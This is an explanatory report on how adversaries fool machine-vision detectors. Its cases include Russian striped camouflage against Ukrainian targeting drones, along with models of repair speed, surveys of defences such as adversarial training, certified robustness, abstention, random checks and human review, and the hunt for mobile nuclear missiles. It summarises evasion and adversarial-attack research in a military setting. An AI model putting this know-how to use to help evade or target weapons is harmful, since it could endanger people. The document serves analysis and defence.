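
The fields rank roughly as follows, from the best feedback to the worst.

| Field | Main source of labels | Feedback about misses | Adversary's control over the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Cardholders and investigators | Days to months | Partial, since the bank knows the cardholder's habits |
| Malware | Antivirus scanners | Up to about a year | Almost complete |
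| Forged media | Expert checks | Only if somebody investigates | Almost complete |
| Money laundering | Reports of suspicion | Rare | Considerable, often across several banks |

Measured performance follows this order only loosely. Laundering is plausibly the worst. Östman and colleagues cite an estimate that efforts against it succeed as little as 0.2% of the time, though that figure covers police and courts as well as models. At the other end, Ant International's model finds 10% to 28% of recorded card and payment fraud within its limit, while retrained detectors of forged audio reach an AUC of 0.92. These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that forged audio is easier to detect. Fraud is also a tiny share of payments, whereas nearly two thirds of the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were fake. Because the fields also differ in their budgets, their data and the consequences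 of a false alarm, comparing four of them can't isolate the effect of feedback.

The ranking is a better guide to how much is known about performance than to performance itself. After three months, a card company can count most of the frauds its model missed, except those that customers overlook. A bank whose money-laundering model has a measured recall of 100% can't tell from its own records whether its true recall is 60% or 6%.

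## How quickly can a deceived model be repaired?

Armies can retrain a deceived model, but the adversary may have changed methods by the time the new version is in use. Photographs that appeared in late May 2026 showed Russian military trucks painted in bold black and white, apparently to protect them from Ukrainian drones with machine vision. Ukraine can train its models to recognise the paint, but Russia can then paint the trucks differently.

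### The painted trucks

Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on Russian supply routes that spring, using cheap drones that reach up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) relays the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of how the drones find targets. An operator flies the drone to a chosen area. Onboard software then takes over, searches the camera's picture for military equipment, marks a target it recognises and steers the drone into it. The campaign's drones include the Hornet, an American-made model with a polystyrene body and a reported price of $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

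Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, cites a 30 May report about a KamAZ truck covered in contrasting stripes. By 1 June, pictures had appeared of a second make of truck, the Ural, and of a second pattern. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes one pattern as zebra-like, with fairly straight lines, and the other as swirling and leaf-like. Both cover most of the truck, including the tyres. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may have developed from the stripes, but the two patterns became public within days of each other, so different units may have painted their trucks differently.

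A week later, on 8 June, a monitoring project reported a different kind of disguise: a military Ural truck in occupied Crimea, repainted in civilian colours and altered to look like a commercial dump truck. The driver wore civilian clothes, but the truck still had military number plates (Khomenko, *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*).

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the black-and-white paint makes the trucks "out of distribution", or unlike the images the model learned from. He said a person can easily see through the disguise, but the model would need retraining on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Russia could then change the pattern, and the model would need retraining again. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, said Russia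 keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting to it, but declined to give specifics.

The patterns resemble the dazzle camouflage that the British navy introduced in 1917. A submarine's crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading before firing a torpedo, and bold shapes on the hull made both harder to judge. A drone that corrects its course until it hits doesn't need this estimate, so dazzle's record at sea is weak evidence of whether paint can protect a truck.

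### Whether the paint works

The evidence consists of photographs and opinions. No account gives the share of painted trucks that drones found or hit, and the experts' statements are mostly conditional. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector if they were missing from its training data, but outsiders don't know what those data contain.

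Ukrainian officers deny that the paint helps. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes a drone regiment commander as saying his unit would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos". He has an interest in discouraging the practice, and he gave no figures.

Some Russian military bloggers were doubtful too, which is more surprising because they presumably want the paint to work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) reports that one channel showed the camouflage to the general-purpose AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. All three recognised the truck and pointed out the camouflage. But these systems run in data centres, while a $6,000 drone has to carry its own computer, and its camera may first capture the truck from far away and at an awkward angle.

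The paint also does not seem to be an adversarial pattern in the strict sense, because Russia probably lacked the model needed to compute one. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, Russian forces took a Hornet apart but did not get the software that makes it work. They may therefore have guessed at the stripes or tested them against a different detector.

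One main reason to expect little from the paint is that a human operator may choose the target. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that the software can identify and attack a target by itself, but that his corps leaves the decision to the operator. To a person watching the video, a striped truck is more conspicuous than a green one. Once the operator picks out a truck, the software only has to follow it from frame to frame, and high-contrast stripes might even make this easier. Newdick therefore supposes that the paint is meant to work earlier, while the software searches for targets on its own.

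The other reason is heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), says that paint does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared, so it would offer little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI adds that the protection depends on how the drone combines its two cameras and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

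The defence ministry says the drone's software compares geometry, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys, but does not say how it combines them. If all three must look right, the drone could reject a painted truck with the right shape and heat as a decoy because its texture looks wrong. A rule meant to protect the drone from decoys would then help the camouflage. If two matches are enough, the paint should make little difference.

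Later reports have not settled the question. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine evidently did not give up on machine vision after the paint appeared. But the figure covers drones used, with no record of how many found a truck, and Ukraine may have retrained the model in the meantime.

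Comparing the share of painted trucks among those hit by drones with their share among all trucks on the same road would give a better answer. Equal shares would suggest that the paint had no effect. If a tenth of the trucks on the road were painted but only a twentieth of those hit were, the paint would have roughly halved a truck's risk, provided that painted and unpainted trucks travelled at similar times with similar protection. Charter 97 cites a count of more than 60 trucks burnt on two highways in three weeks of May, almost all of it before the first photographs. A similar count for June that recorded whether each truck was painted would supply the share among trucks hit. The share among all trucks on the road is harder for outsiders to obtain.

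### The steps of a repair

If the paint fools the model, Ukraine has to notice the failure, collect and label examples, retrain the model and get the new version onto its drones.

A drone that misses a truck generates no report of the miss, so the failure could have gone unnoticed for a long time. But Russian bloggers published the photographs, and anyone with access to the model could have tested it on them the same day. A disguise that people were less likely to photograph and share would have taken longer to discover.

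Developers can collect thousands of pictures quickly from video, since ten seconds at 25 frames a second contain 250. But those 250 all show the same truck on the same stretch of road, and a model trained on them may learn to recognize that truck instead of the striped pattern. The developers need pictures of many trucks, taken from different heights and in different light. They could save time by adding stripes to pictures they already have, as the TNO researchers did with synthetic nets and foliage.

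How long labelling takes depends on the disguise. Anyone can label a striped KamAZ correctly, but to label the Ural disguised as a dump truck, an annotator would have to read the number plate or know what the truck was carrying. A wrong guess also matters more with the Ural, because Ukraine attacks trucks on roads that civilians use.

Computing may be the quickest part of retraining, but developers must also check that the new version has not become worse at something else. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on a pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber says that a model trained on military buses should not also flag school buses. A developer could make a model less sensitive to paint by making it accept almost anything shaped like a truck, but then it would also accept civilian trucks.

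Finally, the new version has to reach the drones. The Azov officer says that units rebuild their drones in their own workshops, but he mentions changes only to engines and communications. Rozouvan says that the American company Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, developed the guidance and targeting system itself, so a correction may have to come from the company. Drones with the old software would be used up quickly even if nobody updated them. Ukraine uses 10,000 drones in three months, or about 110 a day, so a stock of about 1,500 would last two weeks.

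The sources don't give durations for any of these steps. If, for example, noticing the deception takes 4 days, collecting new data 7, labelling it 2, retraining 3 and redeployment 4, the whole repair takes 20 days. Chips twice as fast would save at most a day and a half, because they would only speed up retraining.

### Repainting against retraining

A simple model shows how the two sides' speeds combine. Russia introduces a new pattern every P days, and each repair takes L days. The detector misses every painted truck from the day a pattern appears until the repair is finished, and then finds the trucks normally until the next pattern. If L is less than P, it is blind for L days out of every P. If L is equal to P or greater, each repair arrives when the pattern it was meant for is already out of use. The share of time for which the detector is blind is therefore

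min(L/P, 1),

the smaller of L/P and 1.

| Days between new patterns (P) | Repair takes 20 days | Repair takes 10 days | Repair takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 30 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 15 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a 20-day repair, the detector is blind a third of the time if the pattern changes every 60 days, and all the time if it changes every 15. The bottom row shows that a defender who is far behind can make repairs four times as fast and still gain nothing. One guide to realistic values of P is the Azov officer's statement that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months, and that the enemy may jam a set of radio frequencies within one. His figures don't cover paint, which is cheaper to change than a radio, although repainting a whole fleet takes a lot of labour.

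The model assumes that each pattern is new, that it fools the detector completely, that Russia repaints all its trucks on the same day, and that every repair works. All four assumptions are doubtful, and the first three favour Russia.

If Russia only alternated between stripes and swirls, a detector that retained what it learned about both would fail for 40 days in total. A detector trained on many patterns might also learn to ignore paint and rely on shape. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to prepare a detector for an unlimited supply of patterns. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the tyres that Russia had laid on the wings of its bombers, which made it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. She worried that programmers could spend huge amounts of time on such problems for very little gain.

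A pattern does less harm if it only partly fools the detector. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 45% during the repair, as it did for the camouflaged vehicles in the running example. With L = 20, average recall would be 75% if P = 60 and 45% if P = 15.

Slow repainting helps the defender too. If Russia repaints its fleet at a steady pace over 30 days and Ukraine starts its repair when the first painted truck appears, on average only a third of the trucks carry the new pattern during the 20 days of the repair. The detector then misses 11% of trucks over a 60-day cycle, instead of the 33% it would miss if the whole fleet were repainted at once. The repair would probably take longer than 20 days, though, because there would be few painted trucks to film at first.

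The model is too optimistic for Ukraine because it treats P as a fixed schedule. Russia has no reason to repaint while the current pattern still works, so it can wait until its losses rise again. If it introduces a new pattern R days after each repair, the cycle lasts L + R days and the detector is blind for L/(L + R) of the time. With L = 20 and R = 10, that is 67%, the same as for a fixed schedule of 30 days. Cutting the repair time to 5 days would reduce this to 17% on the fixed schedule, but only to 33% against an opponent who waits, because a faster repair also makes the next pattern arrive sooner. The data therefore depend on the detector, as in performative prediction.

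Russia would need good feedback of its own to do this. A rise in Russian losses could mean that Ukraine had repaired its detector, or that more operators were choosing targets by hand.

Once a detector has learned a camouflage pattern, the paint makes whatever it covers easier to find. Newdick notes that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Russia might then paint stripes on wrecks and sheds to use them as cheap decoys.

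### What drone video records

NATO's inspectors in Kosovo reached some sites three months after the strikes, but an attack drone with a working video link sends back pictures of its target until impact. Ukraine therefore has a recording of the target even if the enemy later removes it from the site. The drone's pictures stop before the explosion, but Altman describes a video taken by one drone while another hit the target.

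Ukraine also gives its units a reason to keep such recordings. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also known as ePoints, units submit video of their strikes. Once reviewers confirm a hit, the unit receives points it can exchange for drones and other equipment. The confirmed videos link a picture of the target before the strike to the outcome, which is the kind of label a developer needs. In January 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would let its allies train AI models on its combat data. Wider access might shorten collection and labelling, because developers who have never been to the front could work from the same footage.

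Confirmed strikes are still selective labels. If the software misses a striped truck but the operator spots it and steers the drone into it, the unit records a confirmed hit, and the software's miss may go unrecorded. The commander who promised to keep burning the "zebras" could therefore succeed even if the paint fooled the detector every time. Measuring the detector's performance requires a record of whether the software or the operator found each target first.

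Suppose 100 painted trucks use a road and drones film 60 of them. Of the filmed trucks, the software marks 20, operators notice another 15, and the other 25 go unnoticed.

| Trucks counted | Number | Marked by the software | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed at the time | 35 | 20 | 57% |
| Visible in the recordings | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| All on the road | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A reviewer who watched all the recordings could find the 25 trucks everyone had overlooked, and those pictures would be the most useful for retraining. The reviewer couldn't find the 40 trucks that no drone filmed, which may have driven at night or on another road. The reviewer might also miss vehicles with a good civilian disguise. Khomenko describes footage of passenger cars loaded with fuel canisters, reportedly for Russian units. From above, such a car would look much like any other, and the reviewer would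 probably label it civilian.

Operators noticed 15 trucks that the software had missed, but this depends on somebody watching the screen. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) reports that people still flew the drones remotely, but that AI would soon take on more of the work as drones multiplied. If one operator oversees several drones and looks mainly at the targets the software has marked, the 15 could fall towards zero. At zero, the only trucks noticed at the time would be the 20 that the software marked, and its apparent recall would rise from 57% to 100%.

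## Which safeguards restore the missing conditions?

Retraining repairs a detector only after an adversary has found a weakness in it. Other safeguards can make weaknesses harder to exploit or reveal them sooner. For each safeguard, the table lists the problem it addresses and its main drawback.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inputs altered to fool the model | Lower accuracy on unaltered inputs |
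| Certified robustness | The same, but with a mathematical proof | Much lower accuracy or far more computing |
| Combining sensors | Inputs that fool one sensor | Equipment, and more misses or more false alarms |
| Abstention | Inputs unlike the training examples | Time to examine the unanswered cases |
| Random checks | Missing feedback about misses | Visits to sites that are mostly empty |
| Human review | Errors that context would reveal | Time and attention |

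### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, developers train a model on pictures that an attack has altered. For each training picture, a program searches S, the set of changes available to the adversary, for the change that most worsens the prediction. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to give the correct answer on the altered picture. This procedure lowers the worst-case error ρ(θ) instead of the average error R(θ) that ordinary training lowers.

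The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Its best-known ranking uses small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. As of April 2026, the top model correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones. An ordinary model scored 94.78% and 0% respectively. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 44.04% under the same attacks, so the method has improved a great deal.

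Further progress may require much more training. The top model's developers used 300 million synthetic pictures, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites research suggesting that scaling up this kind of training is highly inefficient. A perfect score may also be impossible. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures levels off near 90%, partly because some of them fool people too.

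RobustBench scores are upper limits, since a better attack can lower them. One model's score dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers added another attack. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular models.

The leaderboard also makes the loss of accuracy look small, because the ordinary model it lists is not very accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model scores 99.5%, almost six points more than the top robust model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best ordinary model scores 91.0% on unaltered pictures and the most robust model scores 78.80%, which falls to 62.12% when each colour value can change by 4/255. Part of the gap on unaltered pictures comes from differences in design, but robust ImageNet models still score 8.5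 points less on average than ordinary models of the same design. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an attack reduces the best ordinary ImageNet model to 0% accuracy, the most robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures. The trade would be worthwhile at a lower share if mistakes on attacked pictures did more harm than other mistakes, as they often would in war.

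### Protection against the right attack

An army cannot slightly change every pixel in the enemy's picture. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a person detector against patterns that somebody could print or wear. They placed small patches on the objects in the training pictures and added faint changes across each whole picture. The table shows average precision, with a required overlap of 0.50.

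| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on faint changes only | Trained on patches and faint changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no attack | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Photographs, printed patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Simulated people, no attack | 86.4 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Simulated people, patterned clothing | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Simulated people, camouflage-style clothing | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

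The combined training more than doubled the score against patches and lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point. It also helped against patterned clothing, which was not in the training pictures. None of the ten defences that did not use adversarial training scored above 6 against either kind of clothing.

The choice of training attacks mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues trained the detector on patches alone, it scored 35.4 against patches, slightly worse than with ordinary training. The benefit also varied between detectors. Another detector trained with the full method scored only 16.8 against the patterned clothing. These tests were digital, but the trained detector also found people in most frames of four real videos of such clothing.

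A model protected against one kind of attack can still fail against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve. To train a detector to find vehicles under camouflage nets, developers would need pictures of netted vehicles, such as the synthetic ones the TNO researchers made.

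### Proofs that an answer will not change

Certified robustness replaces tests against known attacks with a proof that no change in S can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. One method limits how fast the model's output can change as the picture changes. Suppose a detector reports a vehicle whenever its score is above 0, and changing the picture by a distance d changes the score by at most 2d. If a picture scores 0.8, the detector will still report a vehicle after any change smaller than 0.4. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

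Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this method on ImageNet with models of up to two billion parameters. Their best model for changes up to a distance of 0.14 was right on 57.0% of unaltered pictures and provably stayed right on 41.2% under any change within that distance. For another model, trained for changes up to a distance of 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. Even the larger guarantee doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of √3, or about 1.7, and a camouflage net changes every pixel it covers.

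A second method, randomised smoothing, works with any model. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If the noise has strength σ and a share p of the copies give the winning answer, that answer holds for every change up to the distance

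σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, an answer given for 90% of the copies holds up to a distance of 0.64, and one given for 61% holds up to 0.14.

Certification takes a lot of computing time. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran a model 2,000 times per picture to certify 70% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 0.14. Their faster test takes 51 runs per picture and 56% of pictures pass, but it gives no guarantee for individual pictures. It guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of pictures will pass with an answer that an attacker has changed. Even that holds only if the unaltered pictures come from the same distribution as a calibration set, and an army can break this condition by parking its vehicles somewhere new.

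Other proofs cover patches. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) blocks out different parts of a picture in turn. If the patch is small enough, at least one mask covers it completely, and comparing the answers under different masks can recover the correct answer. The method achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched ImageNet pictures, where an earlier method had failed completely. But the proof assumes a single square patch 16 pixels wide. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* notes that certified defences generally depend on such assumptions about the size and number of patches.

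A certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the picture won't change the answer, not that the answer is correct. If a detector mistakes a well-made decoy for a vehicle, that wrong answer may still have a valid certificate.

### A second sensor

A second sensor can reveal a deception that works on the first. In the earlier example with 300 decoys, the detector reports 90 vehicles and 270 false alarms. Suppose a thermal camera then checks every report and confirms 95% of the vehicles and 30% of the false alarms.

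| | First sensor alone | Both must agree | Both must agree, decoys also imitate heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reported | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| False alarms | 270 | 81 | 237 |
| Precision | 25% | 51% | 27% |
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The thermal camera doubles precision but misses 4.5 real vehicles. In the last column, the decoys give off the right heat, so the camera confirms 95% of them too. Precision then barely improves, and recall is still lower than without the camera.

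This countermeasure can be cheap. According to Breaking Defense, Serbian troops in 1999 put pans of warm water in their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors.

Requiring agreement also makes camouflage more effective, because a vehicle's owner has to fool only one of the two sensors. Suppose the first sensor finds 45 of 100 camouflaged vehicles, and a thermal detector that searches every site independently would find 60. If both must agree, they find 27. If a report from either is enough, they find 78, but the thermal detector's false alarms are added to the first sensor's. An army that uses both nets and decoys can exploit either rule.

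Detectors that merge visible and infrared images before deciding have their own weaknesses. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, disrupted the match between the two images. On four image datasets, one detector's average precision fell from 86–93 to 22–33. Patterns designed for visible light alone did much less damage, which supports the case for a second sensor against simpler attacks. In a test on another detector, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only from 78.4% to 52.1%. However, the researchers produced part of the effect by editing the infrared images, which an army can't do to an enemy's images, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can exploit the weakness in the field.

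### What DARPA has delivered

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried to find more general defences through a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and GARD's aim was to protect models against broad categories of them. DARPA's *GARD* lists what the programme made available to other researchers:

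- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing how well physical adversarial patches work against object detectors
- training materials from Google Research, with sample defences to practise on

These safeguards make it easier to discover that a defence doesn't work, which is valuable because many published defences have failed. None of them defends against broad categories of attack.

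GARD's successor, SABER, is assembling a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* says the operational risks remain "largely unknown" because researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers. One test vehicle carries cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team will have to consider effects on more than one sensor, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

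SABER does not appear to have published any results. AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes four months of planning, then four exercises over nine months. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. If the planning began around then, the exercises would run until about March 2027. The results may also be secret, since an enemy would learn from them which attacks work.

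### Declining to answer

Abstention lets a model pass a picture to a person when it resembles nothing the model has learned, instead of answering anyway. In the camouflage example, the detector finds 45 vehicles and misses 55. If it marked 40 of those 55 sites as unfamiliar, along with 5% of the 855 empty sites where it reported no vehicle, an analyst would have about 83 more pictures to examine. If she recognised every vehicle in them, recall would rise from 45% to 85%.

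Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs works against nets and zebra stripes because they look strange. It fails when the deceptive input looks familiar. The Russian army truck disguised as a dump truck resembles thousands of civilian vehicles, so nothing about its appearance would trigger an abstention. A good decoy likewise resembles the vehicles in the training pictures. Even a strange picture may not trigger an abstention if the test uses the model's own confidence to measure familiarity. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images would probably have passed such a test.

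An adversary can also cause abstentions on purpose. If the owner of the vehicles hung nets at 500 empty sites, the analyst might have 500 more pictures to examine and less time for each. Strict abstention rules have a similar effect even without an adversary. If the model used by Zargarbashi and colleagues abstained whenever it lacked a full certificate, it would leave 30% of pictures unanswered, including many it had classified correctly.

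### Checking what the detector rejected

Random checks of rejected cases can provide the missing feedback about misses. In the camouflage example, 910 sites produce no report, and 55 of them hold a vehicle. A patrol that visited 300 of the 910 at random would find about 18 vehicles. Scaling that up to all 910 sites gives an estimate of 55 missed vehicles, typically off by about 10. An analyst who had believed recall was 90% would learn that it was roughly 40% to 50%. The checks would also supply correctly labelled pictures of netted vehicles, which the developers need for retraining.

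If the checks find nothing, they still limit how many vehicles the detector could be missing. When a share e of the rejected sites hold a vehicle, the chance that n random checks find none is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If 1% of rejected cases were errors, 300 random checks would have about a 5% chance of finding none. So if 300 checks find no errors, the error rate among rejected cases is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, if n checks find no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n.

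A limit of 1% can still allow many misses when real targets are rare. If a detector reports 90 vehicles and rejects 10,000 sites, that limit allows up to 100 missed vehicles, so recall could be as low as 47%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. Banks have the same difficulty. If fraud investigators used 10 of their 100 daily calls to check randomly chosen payments, and 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, they would find about one fraud every 50 days.

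The result also applies only to the period of the checks. A unit that can visit 10 sites a day needs 30 days for 300 checks. An owner who changes camouflage every 30 days would switch to a new pattern by the time the unit finished measuring the old one. Random selection still keeps the owner from predicting which sites the unit will visit, which makes it harder for the owner to arrange for the checks to find nothing.

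Checking a detector's predictions requires a method of establishing the truth that doesn't share the detector's weakness. A second look at the same aerial picture may miss the same camouflage net, and a bank that rechecks a customer for money laundering usually ends up with another suspicion rather than confirmation.

In some settings, people can't or shouldn't make random checks. Patrols can't visit 300 random sites behind enemy lines, although aircraft may be able to photograph some of them from another angle. A court could learn what jailed defendants would have done only by releasing some at random, which might endanger other people. A lender can approve a few loans that its model would refuse and accept the losses, but a bank that knowingly lets suspicious transfers through may be helping criminals and breaking the law. To check people whom a program like Lavender had not marked as militants,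 an army would have to investigate civilians chosen at random. It also can't bomb a random sample of rejected sites to find out what was there.

### People as a safeguard

Human review is often the last check before anyone acts on a prediction. People can use context that a detector lacks, such as knowing that no army would park 50 tanks in an open field. They can also recognise a striped truck the first time they see one. Somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of error would be, as Goldfarb and Lindsay argue.

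But people are deceived too. In one experiment, altered CIFAR-10 pictures fooled people, though the pictures are so small that some are hard to recognise even when unaltered. People with more time can also be wrong, as disagreements over labels in Deepfake-Eval-2024 showed, and decoys in Kosovo fooled trained pilots.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of real vehicles and 20% of false alarms when she examines the pictures. Precision rises from 25% to 61% if she examines all 360 reports in the decoy example, but only to 35% if she accepts half of them without looking. Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to accept reports without looking. Reviewing 360 reports takes 30 hours at five minutes each, but only two hours at 20 seconds each, the time officers said they spent on a junior target marked by Lavender.

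In an alarm experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most volunteers matched their response rate to how often the alarms were true, which is indirect evidence that reviewers defer to a reliable detector. If reviewers behave the same way, they will accept nearly everything from a detector that is usually right, including the few reports that an adversary has caused. But the volunteers were busy with another task, and a reviewer with time to examine each picture might do better.

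Analysts who defer to a model can also corrupt the feedback it learns from. Breaking Defense quotes Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency, on a system that let analysts mark each output as right or wrong so that the model could learn from their answers. If analysts approve outputs without checking them, the model learns to treat its mistakes as correct.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, argues that armies should focus less on a model's reliability and more on how well people and machines together fit their environment. In his account, fit depends on whether the team represents the situation accurately, draws plausible conclusions, and revises them when feedback arrives. He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it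 and lose the skill to take over. A more reliable detector could therefore make human review less effective.

Pfaff proposes the standard of fit for predictions of enemy intentions, but he considers reliability adequate for models that identify enemy vehicles because operators can, at least in principle, verify an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. But NATO's inspectors in Kosovo could not resolve many reported strikes even by visiting the sites. When an adversary can hide the evidence needed to check an identification, identifying vehicles has much the same problem as predicting intentions.

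Fit is also hard to measure. Pfaff wants commanders to assess it in each round of decisions, using feedback from the environment, but he does not test the idea or propose a numerical measure. An adversary can supply some of that feedback. For example, a team that bombs decoys and sees video of burning targets would have little reason to doubt its fit with the environment.

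## Does better AI help the side that hides or the side that searches?

Both sides can use better AI. If a program learns to recognise a missile launcher from a few blurred pixels, the launcher's owner can use the same program to find out which cover hides it best. Strategists have debated which use matters more, mainly in the context of the search for mobile nuclear missiles.

### The hunt for mobile missiles

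A country that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would not need to fear retaliation. Countries protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, or building many of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is weakening the first two protections. According to their summary in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Many arsenals therefore depend mainly on hiding, usually in submarines or on launchers that drive around the country.

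In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The Atlantic Council's *Missile Defense NATO Russia* lists the value of mobile launchers among the lessons potential adversaries have learned from this. Lieber and Press argue that the searchers have improved since. They now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, collect more kinds of signals, and process the data much faster.

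A nuclear launcher also rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) explains that a launcher needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead and its crew apart from the launch crew for safety. These groups have to talk to one another, so a searcher can listen to their communications. The searcher can also follow their vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras, so a camouflage net over the launcher hides only part of the evidence.

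Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge. Their best evidence is an analysis of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that they acknowledge in a footnote that the results don't transfer directly to countries as large as Russia or China. Secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data for submarines. A letter to the editor published by the American Physical Society (APS) objects that they never compare the two sides' progress, even though better sensors may also be more vulnerable to electronic warfare.

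The searcher's task is also unusually strict, because a single surviving launcher can retaliate. Suppose a country has 10 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 10 is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of nuclear retaliation. A detector with 95% recall would be excellent for hunting tanks, but it isn't good enough here. If the chance per launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 10 rises to 90%, but the chance of destroying all of 100 launchers is still only 37%.

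Finding a launcher is also easier than hitting it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the attacker must pass on the location and fire a weapon, and the launcher may move in the meantime. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Continuous tracking would solve this, but the attacker would have to track every launcher at once. Horowitz thinks relying on such tracking puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies.

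### Fog-of-war machines

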